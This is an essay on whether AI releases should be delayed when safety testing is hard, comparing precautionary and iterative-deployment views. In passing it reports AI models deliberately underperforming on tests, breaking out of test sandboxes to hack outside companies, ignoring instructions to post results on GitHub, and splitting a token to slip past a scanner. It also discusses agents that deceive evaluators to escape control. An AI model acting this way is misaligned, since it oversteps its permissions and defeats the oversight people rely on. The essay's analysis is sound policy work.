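# Should an AI model's release wait when its safety is hard to test?

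## What makes a safety test hard, and what delaying a release means

Companies that build large AI models usually test a new one before customers can use it. They want to know whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it does things nobody asked it to do. Some tests are quick, but others take months, cost a lot or end without a clear answer, while the company has a finished product it could be selling. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about what the company should do then.

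Suppose a company has a new model ready to sell that writes better code than the model now on sale, and a competitor will probably have something similar within a few months. Quick tests have found nothing alarming. The test that matters most would measure whether people with no training in biology get further in a laboratory with the model's help than without it. That test would require volunteers, a laboratory and several months, and competent readers might still disagree about what the result meant. The company can sell the model to everyone now, sell it to a few customers, or wait.

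Real cases are rarely this simple. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had a finding to act on, but the decision is harder when the tests produce no finding, or one that nobody trusts.

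### Evaluations, safeguards and forms of release

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. The evaluator sets tasks, such as finding the flaw in a program or correcting a laboratory protocol, and counts the successes. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a success proves the model has the ability, but a failure proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or further training. (The effort to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation.) Because the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, an evaluation can show danger more easily than it can show safety.

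Companies nevertheless relied for some time on low scores. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, which dates from the period of OpenAI's early "o1" models, explains the reasoning that a model is safe to release if it cannot do dangerous things. Once a model can do them, that argument fails, and the developer has to rely on safeguards, which are measures that limit the harm from a capable model. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, restrict who has access, or add a misuse classifier, a separate model that detects and blocks harmful requests or outputs. These safeguards also need to be tested. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the possibility of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place "and how they test them".

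Release means making a model available outside the company. A limited release goes to selected customers. A general release usually goes to the public through a hosted service, which runs the model on computers the developer controls, so the developer can still change it or switch it off. With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters, and the developer cannot get them back. A staged release starts with a small group and widens as evidence or safeguards improve. Internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, is not a release and can begin well before one or continue without one.

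### Seven ways for a test to be hard

A model's safety can be hard to test for several largely unrelated reasons. The most obvious is that a test is slow or expensive. Transformer describes red teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand for dangerous behaviour, as slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks.

Some failures are hard to test for because they are rare. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations, an incident listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If each break-in happened in a single, separate run, the rate was about one in 47,000. When a failure has probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. For small $p$, that chance reaches 95% when $n$ is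 about $3/p$, which is roughly 141,000 runs at this rate. An evaluator who stopped after a thousand runs would miss the failure about 98 times in 100. The true rate in ordinary use could be very different.

Elicitation can also miss much of what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of software vulnerability. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure for using them, without retraining it. It then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Anyone who had relied on the first result to release the model would have underestimated what it could do.

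A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Barnett and Thiergart describe a system that works out that it is being tested for hacking ability and deliberately does badly. Repeating the same test would not help much, since the model could do badly every time.

A benchmark can also be saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum, or to human experts, that the score no longer distinguishes a worrying model from a harmless one. Lab-Bench, a test of practical biology skills, appeared in July 2024. Transformer reports that by September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the test's questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

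Transformer says a score of 75% does not necessarily make a model dangerous, but it does mean that low scores can no longer serve as the evidence of safety. The difficulty here is that nobody agrees what result would count as dangerous, and even a perfectly accurate measurement would not resolve that. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists setting risk criteria, accepting risk and deciding whether to deploy among the areas with open problems.

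Finally, running the test can be dangerous. A realistic test of hacking needs a model that tries to hack, and the barrier around it may fail. KTVU's list for 2026 includes two examples. In a test in May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies, by guessing passwords in one case and by finding login details in a public repository in the other two. In a test of Meta's Muse model run by the security firm Irregular, a configuration error gave the model internet access and it hacked another company.

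More time helps with some of these more than others. A search for a rare failure may be expensive but not slow, because a company can buy more runs and often do them in parallel. A laboratory study with volunteers is slow however much the company spends. Waiting doesn't help with a saturated benchmark unless someone uses the time to build a harder one.

### Whether to test and whether to wait

People who call a test too hard may mean that the difficulty excuses the developer from running it, or they may mean that the difficulty is, or is not, a good reason to delay the release. These claims are easy to confuse. Someone who says "We cannot measure this properly, so there is nothing to wait for" is drawing a conclusion about the release date from a claim about whether to run the test. So is someone who says "We have to measure this, so we have to wait". For the company with the laboratory study,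 there are four combinations of testing or not testing and delaying or not delaying.

| | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Run the hard test** | Sell the model while the study goes on, and change or withdraw it if the result is bad | Keep the model off the market until the study ends |
| **Skip the hard test** | Sell the model on the strength of the quick tests | Keep the model off the market without a study, until safeguards or test methods improve |

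If the answer to the first question is no, the company must run the study even though it is difficult, which rules out the bottom row. The duty to test doesn't determine which cell of the top row to choose. That depends on factors such as how likely the study is to change the decision, what would be lost by waiting, and how much harm the model could do before the result arrives. If a bad result arrives in month four, a company that sells to fifty vetted customers through a hosted service can still act on it, but a company that has published open weights can't recall the model.

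A good reason for skipping a safety test does not settle whether to release the model. If the only informative test is too dangerous to run, the company may be right to skip it, but it then knows no more about the model than it did before, which could be a reason to delay the release.

Actual positions come apart in the same way. Henshall (2024), in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, interviewed Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's own policy director, Chris Painter, told him that "the evals are not ready". Barnes still thought it better for a company to publish a flawed testing plan than to publish none, so in her view difficulty was no excuse. She also thought the best course would be to stop building ever-larger models until people understood and managed the risks better. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture,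 wanted an international ban on models above a certain size, and he objected to building policy on the tests at all. Barnes and Leahy thus agreed about slowing down while disagreeing about what the tests were worth. (They were talking about building models, which is an earlier step than releasing them, but the two questions separate there too.)

Hardly anyone defends the bottom-left cell on the grounds that testing is hard. The closest argument in Henshall's article comes from the leaders of Meta and Cohere at the time, who thought the risks in question were far-fetched. If they were right, the test would be unnecessary however hard it was to run.

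### Four things a company can delay

"Delay" is also ambiguous, because a company can delay training a model, using it internally, giving it to selected customers, or releasing it generally. Anthropic's announcements of 30 November 2026 covered all of these except release to selected customers. The company delayed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also adopted an experimental wait of 14 days before it uses a newly trained model that "advances the frontier" in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait doesn't apply to other internal uses, and safety work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic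 had also put off the general release of some finished models until it was better at detecting and preventing misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* treats that pause as separate from the pretraining delay.

The summary line of Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay of the model's "release", but pretraining had not begun, so there was no model to release. Anthropic was still releasing other models. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter commentary by Tech Trenches, notes that new versions of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models had come out on 9 November.

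OpenAI's decisions in September also need to be distinguished. Beaumont reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models one week and held back GPT-6.1 Astra the next. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused some training for several weeks that summer, after its models took unauthorised actions. That pause interrupted work on unreleased models and did not keep any finished product off the market.

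These delays guard against different things. While training is delayed, there is no new model for anyone to steal or misuse. Delaying general release keeps the model from the public but does not prevent harm inside the company. Mills (2026) reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that some staff doubted that some models should ever be released. Insiders had also discussed keeping future models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's summary of the same reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

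Delays also differ in how well outsiders can check them. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. A reader of StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, which quoted the announcement, asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. The suspicion is reasonable but can go too far, because Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market filing. Tech Trenches accepts that something in the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in the filing carries legal risk. A hold on general release is somewhat easier to observe, at least when outsiders know that the model exists.

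A proposed rule can cover several stages. Amodei wants the law to block "the training or deployment" of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also proposes a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models, according to Business Today. That wait would not by itself keep the model from customers.

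When the important test is hard, a company considering a limited or general release has three main options. It can hold the model until someone shows that the model is safe enough. It can release the model, usually in stages and with safeguards, and learn from use what the tests did not reveal. Or it can test for a period fixed in advance and then decide on whatever evidence it has.

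## The case for holding a model back until its safety is shown

People who would hold the model back usually argue that a capable enough model could cause severe harm, and that the company that built it created that risk and is in the best position to study it. They add that a weak test that finds nothing is little evidence that the model is safe. They therefore put the burden of proof on the company, which should produce better evidence of safety and not release the model until it has.

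Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, made this case to US senators in July 2023. His *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches, whose providers, he writes, must show that their products meet specified safety criteria before selling them. He adds, "If that's not possible, so be it." On this view, a provider who cannot work out how to show this may not sell the product, and the regulator has no duty to solve the problem for them. That December, in his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) to a Senate forum, he again asked that developers "demonstrate rigorously to regulators" that their systems are safe before releasing them.

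### From possible harm to a duty to wait

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), warn of large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control. Some of the evidence of such harms that Russell gave the senators was fairly thin. In one exercise at MIT, chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens to students and explain how to make them from synthetic DNA. The exercise showed what the chatbots wrote, but it provides much less evidence about whether a student could have followed the instructions.

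AI models can already break into real companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the environment built for an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* cites incidents like this one as grounds for slowing down, but concedes that today's models are not yet willing or able to do something like disable the power grid of the north-eastern United States. Catastrophe is still a forecast, but the argument for holding a model back only requires it to be likely enough that somebody ought to check for it.

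The claim that the developer should investigate a model's safety is easier to accept. The company has the model before anyone else does, knows how it trained it, can run versions without safeguards and will keep the profits. But even though the company is best placed to investigate, it may not be able to do so well. Russell's testimony describes the internal workings of large models as a mystery, and that applies to the people who build them too. The company also has a stake in the answer, so there is good reason for someone else to judge the evidence. Medicines are handled this way, with the manufacturer paying for the trials and a regulator reviewing them.

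The claim about weak tests needs a small correction. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Their test catches a dangerous model with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d)+0.9}$$

When $d$ is 0.95, this is about 0.6%. When $d$ is 0.2, it is about 8%, barely lower than before the test. So passing a weak test is only slight evidence of safety. Evaluators also may not know $d$. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's low first score on software flaws gave no indication of how much the score would rise with better tools.

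The last step, from missing evidence to a duty to wait, is a moral claim about who should bear the loss. If a company holds back a safe model, it loses sales and its customers have to wait. If it releases a dangerous one, the people harmed may never have agreed to the risk, and some of the harm may be permanent. Most people find this argument at least somewhat persuasive, but someone who thinks waiting causes large losses can accept every premise and still reject the conclusion.

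### What each rule rewards

Russell also argues that rules putting the burden on developers would ensure that they do more research on making AI systems predictable and controllable. Without such rules, a company can gain from not knowing whether its model is safe.

Suppose a company expects to earn $500 million from a new model, but no good test exists for the danger that worries people. The company could develop one for $50 million and thinks the model has a 70% chance of passing. If the model fails, it stays off the market. The expected profit from developing the test is then $0.7 \times 500 - 50 = 300$ million dollars, whichever rule is in force.

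| | Leave the test undeveloped | Develop the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Company may release unless someone shows danger** | $500 million | $300 million |
| **Company may release only with evidence of safety** | Nothing | $300 million |

Finding out whether its model is dangerous costs the company $200 million under the permissive rule but earns it $300 million under the strict rule. Under the permissive rule, the test can go undone without anyone acting in bad faith, because other work always takes priority.

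Liability could change the top row. Suppose a model that would have failed the test costs the company $L$ million dollars in damages. Releasing it untested is then worth $500 - 0.3L$, and developing the test becomes the better choice once $L$ passes about 667. *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of a webinar he gave that January, describes him making a strong case for liability as a way to govern AI. The weakness of liability is that a court cannot collect more than the company owns, so the deterrent stops growing when harms become extreme.

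Chemicals law offers a comparison, because the United States and the European Union place the burden of proof differently. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency could order a company to test a chemical only after finding that existing data were inadequate, and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or was made in large quantities with substantial exposure. To make the finding about risk, the agency needed some evidence of risk before it could order the tests that would provide more, and a company that had run no tests had given it none. Companies had to notify the agency before making a new chemical, but the Act did not generally require them to test it first. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency had required testing for fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals that were in commerce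 when its reviews began in 1979. Congress amended the Act in 2016 to let the agency order tests without first finding that a chemical might pose a risk.

Article 5 of the EU's 2006 REACH regulation is titled "No data, no market". Companies may not make or sell a substance in the EU until they have completed any registration the regulation requires. The duty to register generally begins at one tonne a year. Registration must include data on the substance's properties, with more data for larger quantities, so a company that has not done the required tests cannot sell the substance.

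This only partly supports the incentive argument. REACH requires data, which is a weaker demand than evidence of safety. A company can register a substance that its own data show to be hazardous, and the authorities then have to decide whether to restrict it. Chemists also had established methods for most of the tests, whereas an AI company may have to invent the method. If the company can't sell its model until it passes, it has every reason to invent a test that the model will pass. The strict rule therefore rewards good tests only if someone independent can judge whether a test is good.

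A requirement to wait also has to bind competitors. According to Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, a company that refused, by itself, to release its next system until it had solved the problem of control would go out of business, and its investors would fire whoever made the decision. That may be too pessimistic about short delays, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. But OpenAI knew what was wrong with that model, whereas a company waiting for a test that nobody has invented cannot tell its investors when the wait will end.

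### Agents that nobody can test safely

So far the argument rests on the assumption that waiting eventually produces a test. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, deny this for long-term planning agents, AI systems that choose their actions to achieve goals far in the future. Such an agent would usually achieve its goal better if nobody could interrupt or change it, so it has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control.

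An evaluator needs to find out whether the agent would take control if it could. In a sealed environment, the agent has no real opportunity to do so. A capable agent may recognise this and behave well, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from its good behaviour. If the evaluator gives it a real opportunity, the test may cause the disaster it was meant to rule out. More time for testing doesn't solve this problem. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

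A system doesn't need much intelligence to behave differently under test. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, recalls a case from research on simulated evolution. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from replicating faster, so he measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because Ofria had given the organisms the same inputs in every test and they had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

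Much depends on how capable a model must be to count as "sufficiently capable". Anthropic found its models' break-ins by reviewing its own test records, so evaluators can still catch some of what today's models do, though this doesn't show how much they miss. The company with a new coding model is probably not yet selling something whose safety is impossible to test. If it were, the incentive argument would fail too, because the prospect of lost revenue can't lead a company to develop a test that cannot exist. The rule would then prohibit that kind of agent, and a company could gain only by building something else.

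The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, also thinks the wait would be long. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply to Amodei's essay published on 1 December 2026, Lifland (2026) writes that "many years of slowdown" are needed to make the risk very small, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he calls for, so he thinks it probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate that agreement. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

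The delays discussed in November look small compared with a wait of years. The Project's model predicts that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The mandatory wait that Amodei proposes before companies use a new model in AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two months. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they come from the Project's own model of how AI progress speeds up further AI progress. The claim about "many years" is a judgement about superintelligence, so it does not imply that next month's coding model should be held back until the 2030s. Still, a reader who shares that judgement will see little point in arguing over release dates one model at a time.

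### Whether any model could pass

One objection is that nobody ever proves anything safe, so the rule would forbid every release. Bronwyn Howell, in an interview for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), describes the precautionary principle in roughly these terms. She says it lets people go ahead with something new only if they can guarantee no harm, or in tightly prescribed ways.

If "show" means "prove mathematically", the objection holds for every large model now in use. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Benchmarks* that even checking that a language model will start every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. A proof that the model will never help a terrorist is much further away.

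Russell sometimes seems willing to accept this consequence. According to Stellar Moments' summary, he suggests that training a giant black box may not be a workable way to build AI, since it cannot support the guarantees people need. He compares the industry to an airline that breeds enormous birds to carry passengers and cannot explain why the birds keep eating them. He also signed an open letter saying that human-level AI should not exist until it is clear how to make it safe, but he told Handelsblatt (2026) that the letter was not meant as a call for a ban. The two positions are compatible only if some other way of building AI can meet the standard, and nobody has yet built a general-purpose system that does.

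More modest versions of the rule are easier to defend. One limits the duty to severe or plainly unacceptable harms. Russell admits in the same interview that "safe" is hard to define for AI. An aircraft should not touch the ground unless the pilot wants it to, but a general-purpose model has countless uses and can do harm in countless ways. He would therefore draw red lines around particular behaviours, such as copying itself without permission, passing itself off as a human or advising terrorists on biological weapons. A company would not have to show that its model never gives bad tax advice. Russell concedes that a system could respect every red line and still do harm.

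Another version replaces proof with a stated level of risk. Russell describes how this works for nuclear power in an article that the blog post *Red Lines* (2025) reprints with a critic's comments interspersed. Operators must show that the expected time before damage to the reactor core exceeds a set minimum. They use a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine to make the whole system fail. If two pumps each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that year is one in a million. The operator's estimate may be wrong, but a regulator can challenge its assumptions, such as whether the failures really are independent. If a tenth of the failures come from a manufacturing defect that the pumps share, the chance is closer to one in ten thousand.

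AI companies cannot yet show that the worst harms are unlikely enough. According to Stellar Moments, Russell suggested that people might tolerate a model impersonating a human once a month, while the limit for human extinction should be perhaps one chance in 100 million a year. Confirming the second figure by observation would take some 300 million years of operation without a failure, by the $3/p$ rule. The figure would have to come from an understanding of the parts, as it does for a reactor, but a neural network has no components with known failure rates. Malicious users also search for inputs that break a model, so a failure rate measured on ordinary requests does not apply to theirs. Stellar Moments accepts that quantitative risk assessment of language models is impossible for now.

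A company could show narrower claims to be true. In the laboratory study of whether a model helps people with no training in biology, one group of volunteers would attempt the task with the model and another without it. If a fifth of each group succeeded, about 90 volunteers per group would be enough for the company to say with 95% confidence that the model raises the success rate by less than ten percentage points. Lowering that limit to five points would require about 350 per group. This is slow and expensive, but a company could do it, so the rule would not forbid every release.

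Someone would still have to decide whether ten points is acceptable, and whether the laboratory task resembles what a terrorist would have to do. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls about blocking releases are unavoidable with current risk assessment. He would give governments the power to block releases anyway, because he trusts companies' own weighing of risks and benefits even less. He prefers to slow AI down by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, rather than through rules that depend on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use.

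### Whether AI resembles other regulated products

Russell's argument relies heavily on comparisons with aircraft and medicines, which critics have attacked on several grounds. Stanovsky and colleagues say that tests of cars and drugs are informative because a causal theory connects the test to later use. Force is mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should protect them at 30. Deep learning has no such theory. They imagine a regulator checking that a talking toy refuses dangerous requests. Every dangerous request on the regulator's list happens to contain the word "help", and no safe one does. A toy that had learned only to refuse sentences containing "help" would pass, but it would explain how to build a bomb to a child who asked without using that word.

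The example is good, but Stanovsky and colleagues go too far in concluding that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. If the regulator drew a large random sample of the requests that children actually make, the toy's failure rate on that sample would be a fair estimate of its failure rate on similar requests, even if nobody knew how the toy works. The estimate becomes unreliable when children start asking different things or when someone sets out to fool the toy. These are serious limitations, especially for the severe harms that the argument is about. Stanovsky and colleagues would respond by requiring human oversight wherever the stakes are high. That would permit some releases, but it gives no reason to expect that a company that waits will eventually have the evidence.

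Korzekwa has a different complaint, that an inspection just before release comes too late. Inspecting a car before it goes on the road makes sense because a faulty brake line is no danger to the public until then. But an AI system can do harm while its developers are still building and testing it, as Hugging Face found out in July 2026. He allows that rules like those for product safety may still be useful as part of a larger scheme. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* likewise says that testing before deployment is necessary but not sufficient. It adds that someone could steal a model that the developer had rightly decided not to release, and it calls for governments to define which systems are too risky to develop.

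The critic whose comments run through *Red Lines* thinks that Russell has the history backwards. Nobody set out to build a safe aircraft, because nobody knew how to build a powered aircraft at all. Inventors first had to find a combination of wings, rudder and engine that would fly. Aviation then became safe through experience, and many pilots died in the process. On this view, people can't meet a demand for safety at the start, because they can only learn what they need to know by building and using the technology. This is a fair account of early aviation, but those pilots mostly chose to take the risk, whereas a released model might also harm many people who have never used it.

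## The case for releasing and learning from use

Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI tests a model, releases it, watches how people use it, fixes what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next model. In its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It says that this approach teaches it about safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit from AI.

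### What users find that testers miss

Customers use a model far more than testers can, so they soon meet the rare failures that tests miss. If a model gives dangerous advice once in ten million conversations and customers hold 50 million a day, it will do so about five times on the first day. Tests also leave out any use that no tester has imagined.

OpenAI's early experience with GPT-3 shows how a company can learn from a model's use. When OpenAI began giving outside developers access to the model in June 2020, it had prepared mainly for misleading political content and malware. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 in a much wider range of ways, such as writing spam for dubious medical products. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's outputs because earlier propaganda campaigns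 had used long articles. A pilot study found that the limit had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI's staff came to suspect that short posts were the greater risk.

OpenAI corrected both its list of threats and one of its safeguards after seeing how people used GPT-3. But GPT-3 could do little harm by today's standards, so learning this way carried little risk. OpenAI had also started with a private trial and studied long outputs with a small number of customers, so it didn't need a general release to learn that its length limit was not working.

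The claim about adaptation depends on whether AI improves gradually or in sudden jumps. OpenAI says it initially held back GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, because it then expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If that is right, faults in this year's models help predict faults in next year's, and schools, banks and security teams face several small changes rather than one large one. If a new model can do much more than its predecessor, experience with the predecessor helps less. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive".

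The simplest argument for releasing a model is that people can benefit from it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. While a better model is held back, researchers, patients and cybersecurity teams go without any further help it would have given them.

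Altman also told Politico in October 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people's agency, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things*. He expects people to do "orders of magnitude more good stuff than bad stuff" with AI, and doesn't want a few organisations or governments to control it. Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that in the same interview he said he would turn down a bargain that guaranteed no big cyberattacks, no scams and no misuse. He is not willing to accept catastrophic risks, and he counts a serious loss of control over AI as one.

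### OpenAI's position after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI restated its case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). The company had given some staff access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one exercise, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox meant to keep it off the internet, then submitted its results on GitHub.

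In another case, the model was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the model, so it split the token in two and reassembled it while its program was running. OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that reviews the model's full sequence of actions and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

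This is good evidence that a fixed set of tests will miss things, but weaker evidence for release, because OpenAI learned it from its own staff's use, without selling the model to anyone. Even that limited use was not fully contained. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries used the method. A better way to train a small language model does no harm when it gets out, but some other leaks would be harmful.

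The break-in at Hugging Face happened the same month. Altman called it the "biggest single redirection" in OpenAI's safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, and said no company had solved alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems consistent with human values. In November he said it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

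OpenAI's essay of 30 November moves some way towards Russell's position. According to the summary in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it says companies should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI would therefore still learn from use, but would want evidence before each large step. The company had never proposed release as a substitute for testing. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how outside groups tested GPT-5 for hacking ability, deception and help with laboratory work, sometimes on versions without safeguards.

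### Narayanan and Kapoor on where harm comes from

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a separate argument against relying on tests of the model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in Normal Tech, they say that safety depends largely on who uses a model and in what setting, so examining the model alone usually can't establish it.

Their best example is phishing. A phishing email might tell someone that a project deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. Plenty of honest emails do the same. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer couldn't stop its model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether. They make a similar point about biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary bioengineering, and the hard parts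 are getting materials, growing the organism and spreading it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks happen, for example in the scanners that email services already run. They would also ask about a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. As part of a larger group of researchers, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in non-consensual sexual imagery. The company with the new coding model would then have to ask how much more damage an attacker could do with it than with the models already on sale.

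Narayanan and Kapoor would still test models, but for early warning. Defenders need to know if a model can carry out a whole cyberattack, from picking the victim to covering its tracks. The two want outsiders to lead the testing because a developer has little reason to look for a danger it can't remove.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicts that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. It favours making society resilient over restricting who can have the technology. Such slow change would leave time to build many of the defences after a model is released.

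Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions, including for sexual images of children, and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. That limit matters more now than in 2024, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without being asked to, and no malicious user was hiding a purpose from them.

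Early warning can also conflict with quick release. A warning about a new hacking ability helps defenders most if they get it before attackers get the model. Someone who accepts everything in the Normal Tech essay could still want a company to delay its model's release for a few weeks while others repair their systems.

Other opponents of a slowdown think people exaggerate the danger. In September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, said caution was warranted but the warnings were "becoming a panic". He said AI companies should manage the risks themselves. Others argued that restrictions would help China overtake the United States.

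Huang sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down, which is a reason to check his claim but not to think it false. The bigger problem is that extinction is only one of the harms at issue. A company could agree with him and still not know whether its model helps people make a biological weapon. Sacks's view is compatible with any delay a company chooses for itself, including the one OpenAI had just announced.

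### The cost of waiting for nearly perfect cars

The best-known calculation in favour of early release is about driverless cars. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND, compares allowing sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

In simplified form, the number of lives the cars save in year $t$ is

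$$D_t \, s_t \, (1-r_t)$$

Here $D_t$ is the number of road deaths there would be without driverless cars, $s_t$ is the share of miles they drive, and $r_t$ is their death rate divided by that of human drivers. With 37,000 deaths a year, roughly the American figure for 2016, cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of the miles save 185 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles save about 26,600. Selling the cars early therefore saves few lives at first, and most of the gain comes from getting very safe cars into wide use sooner.

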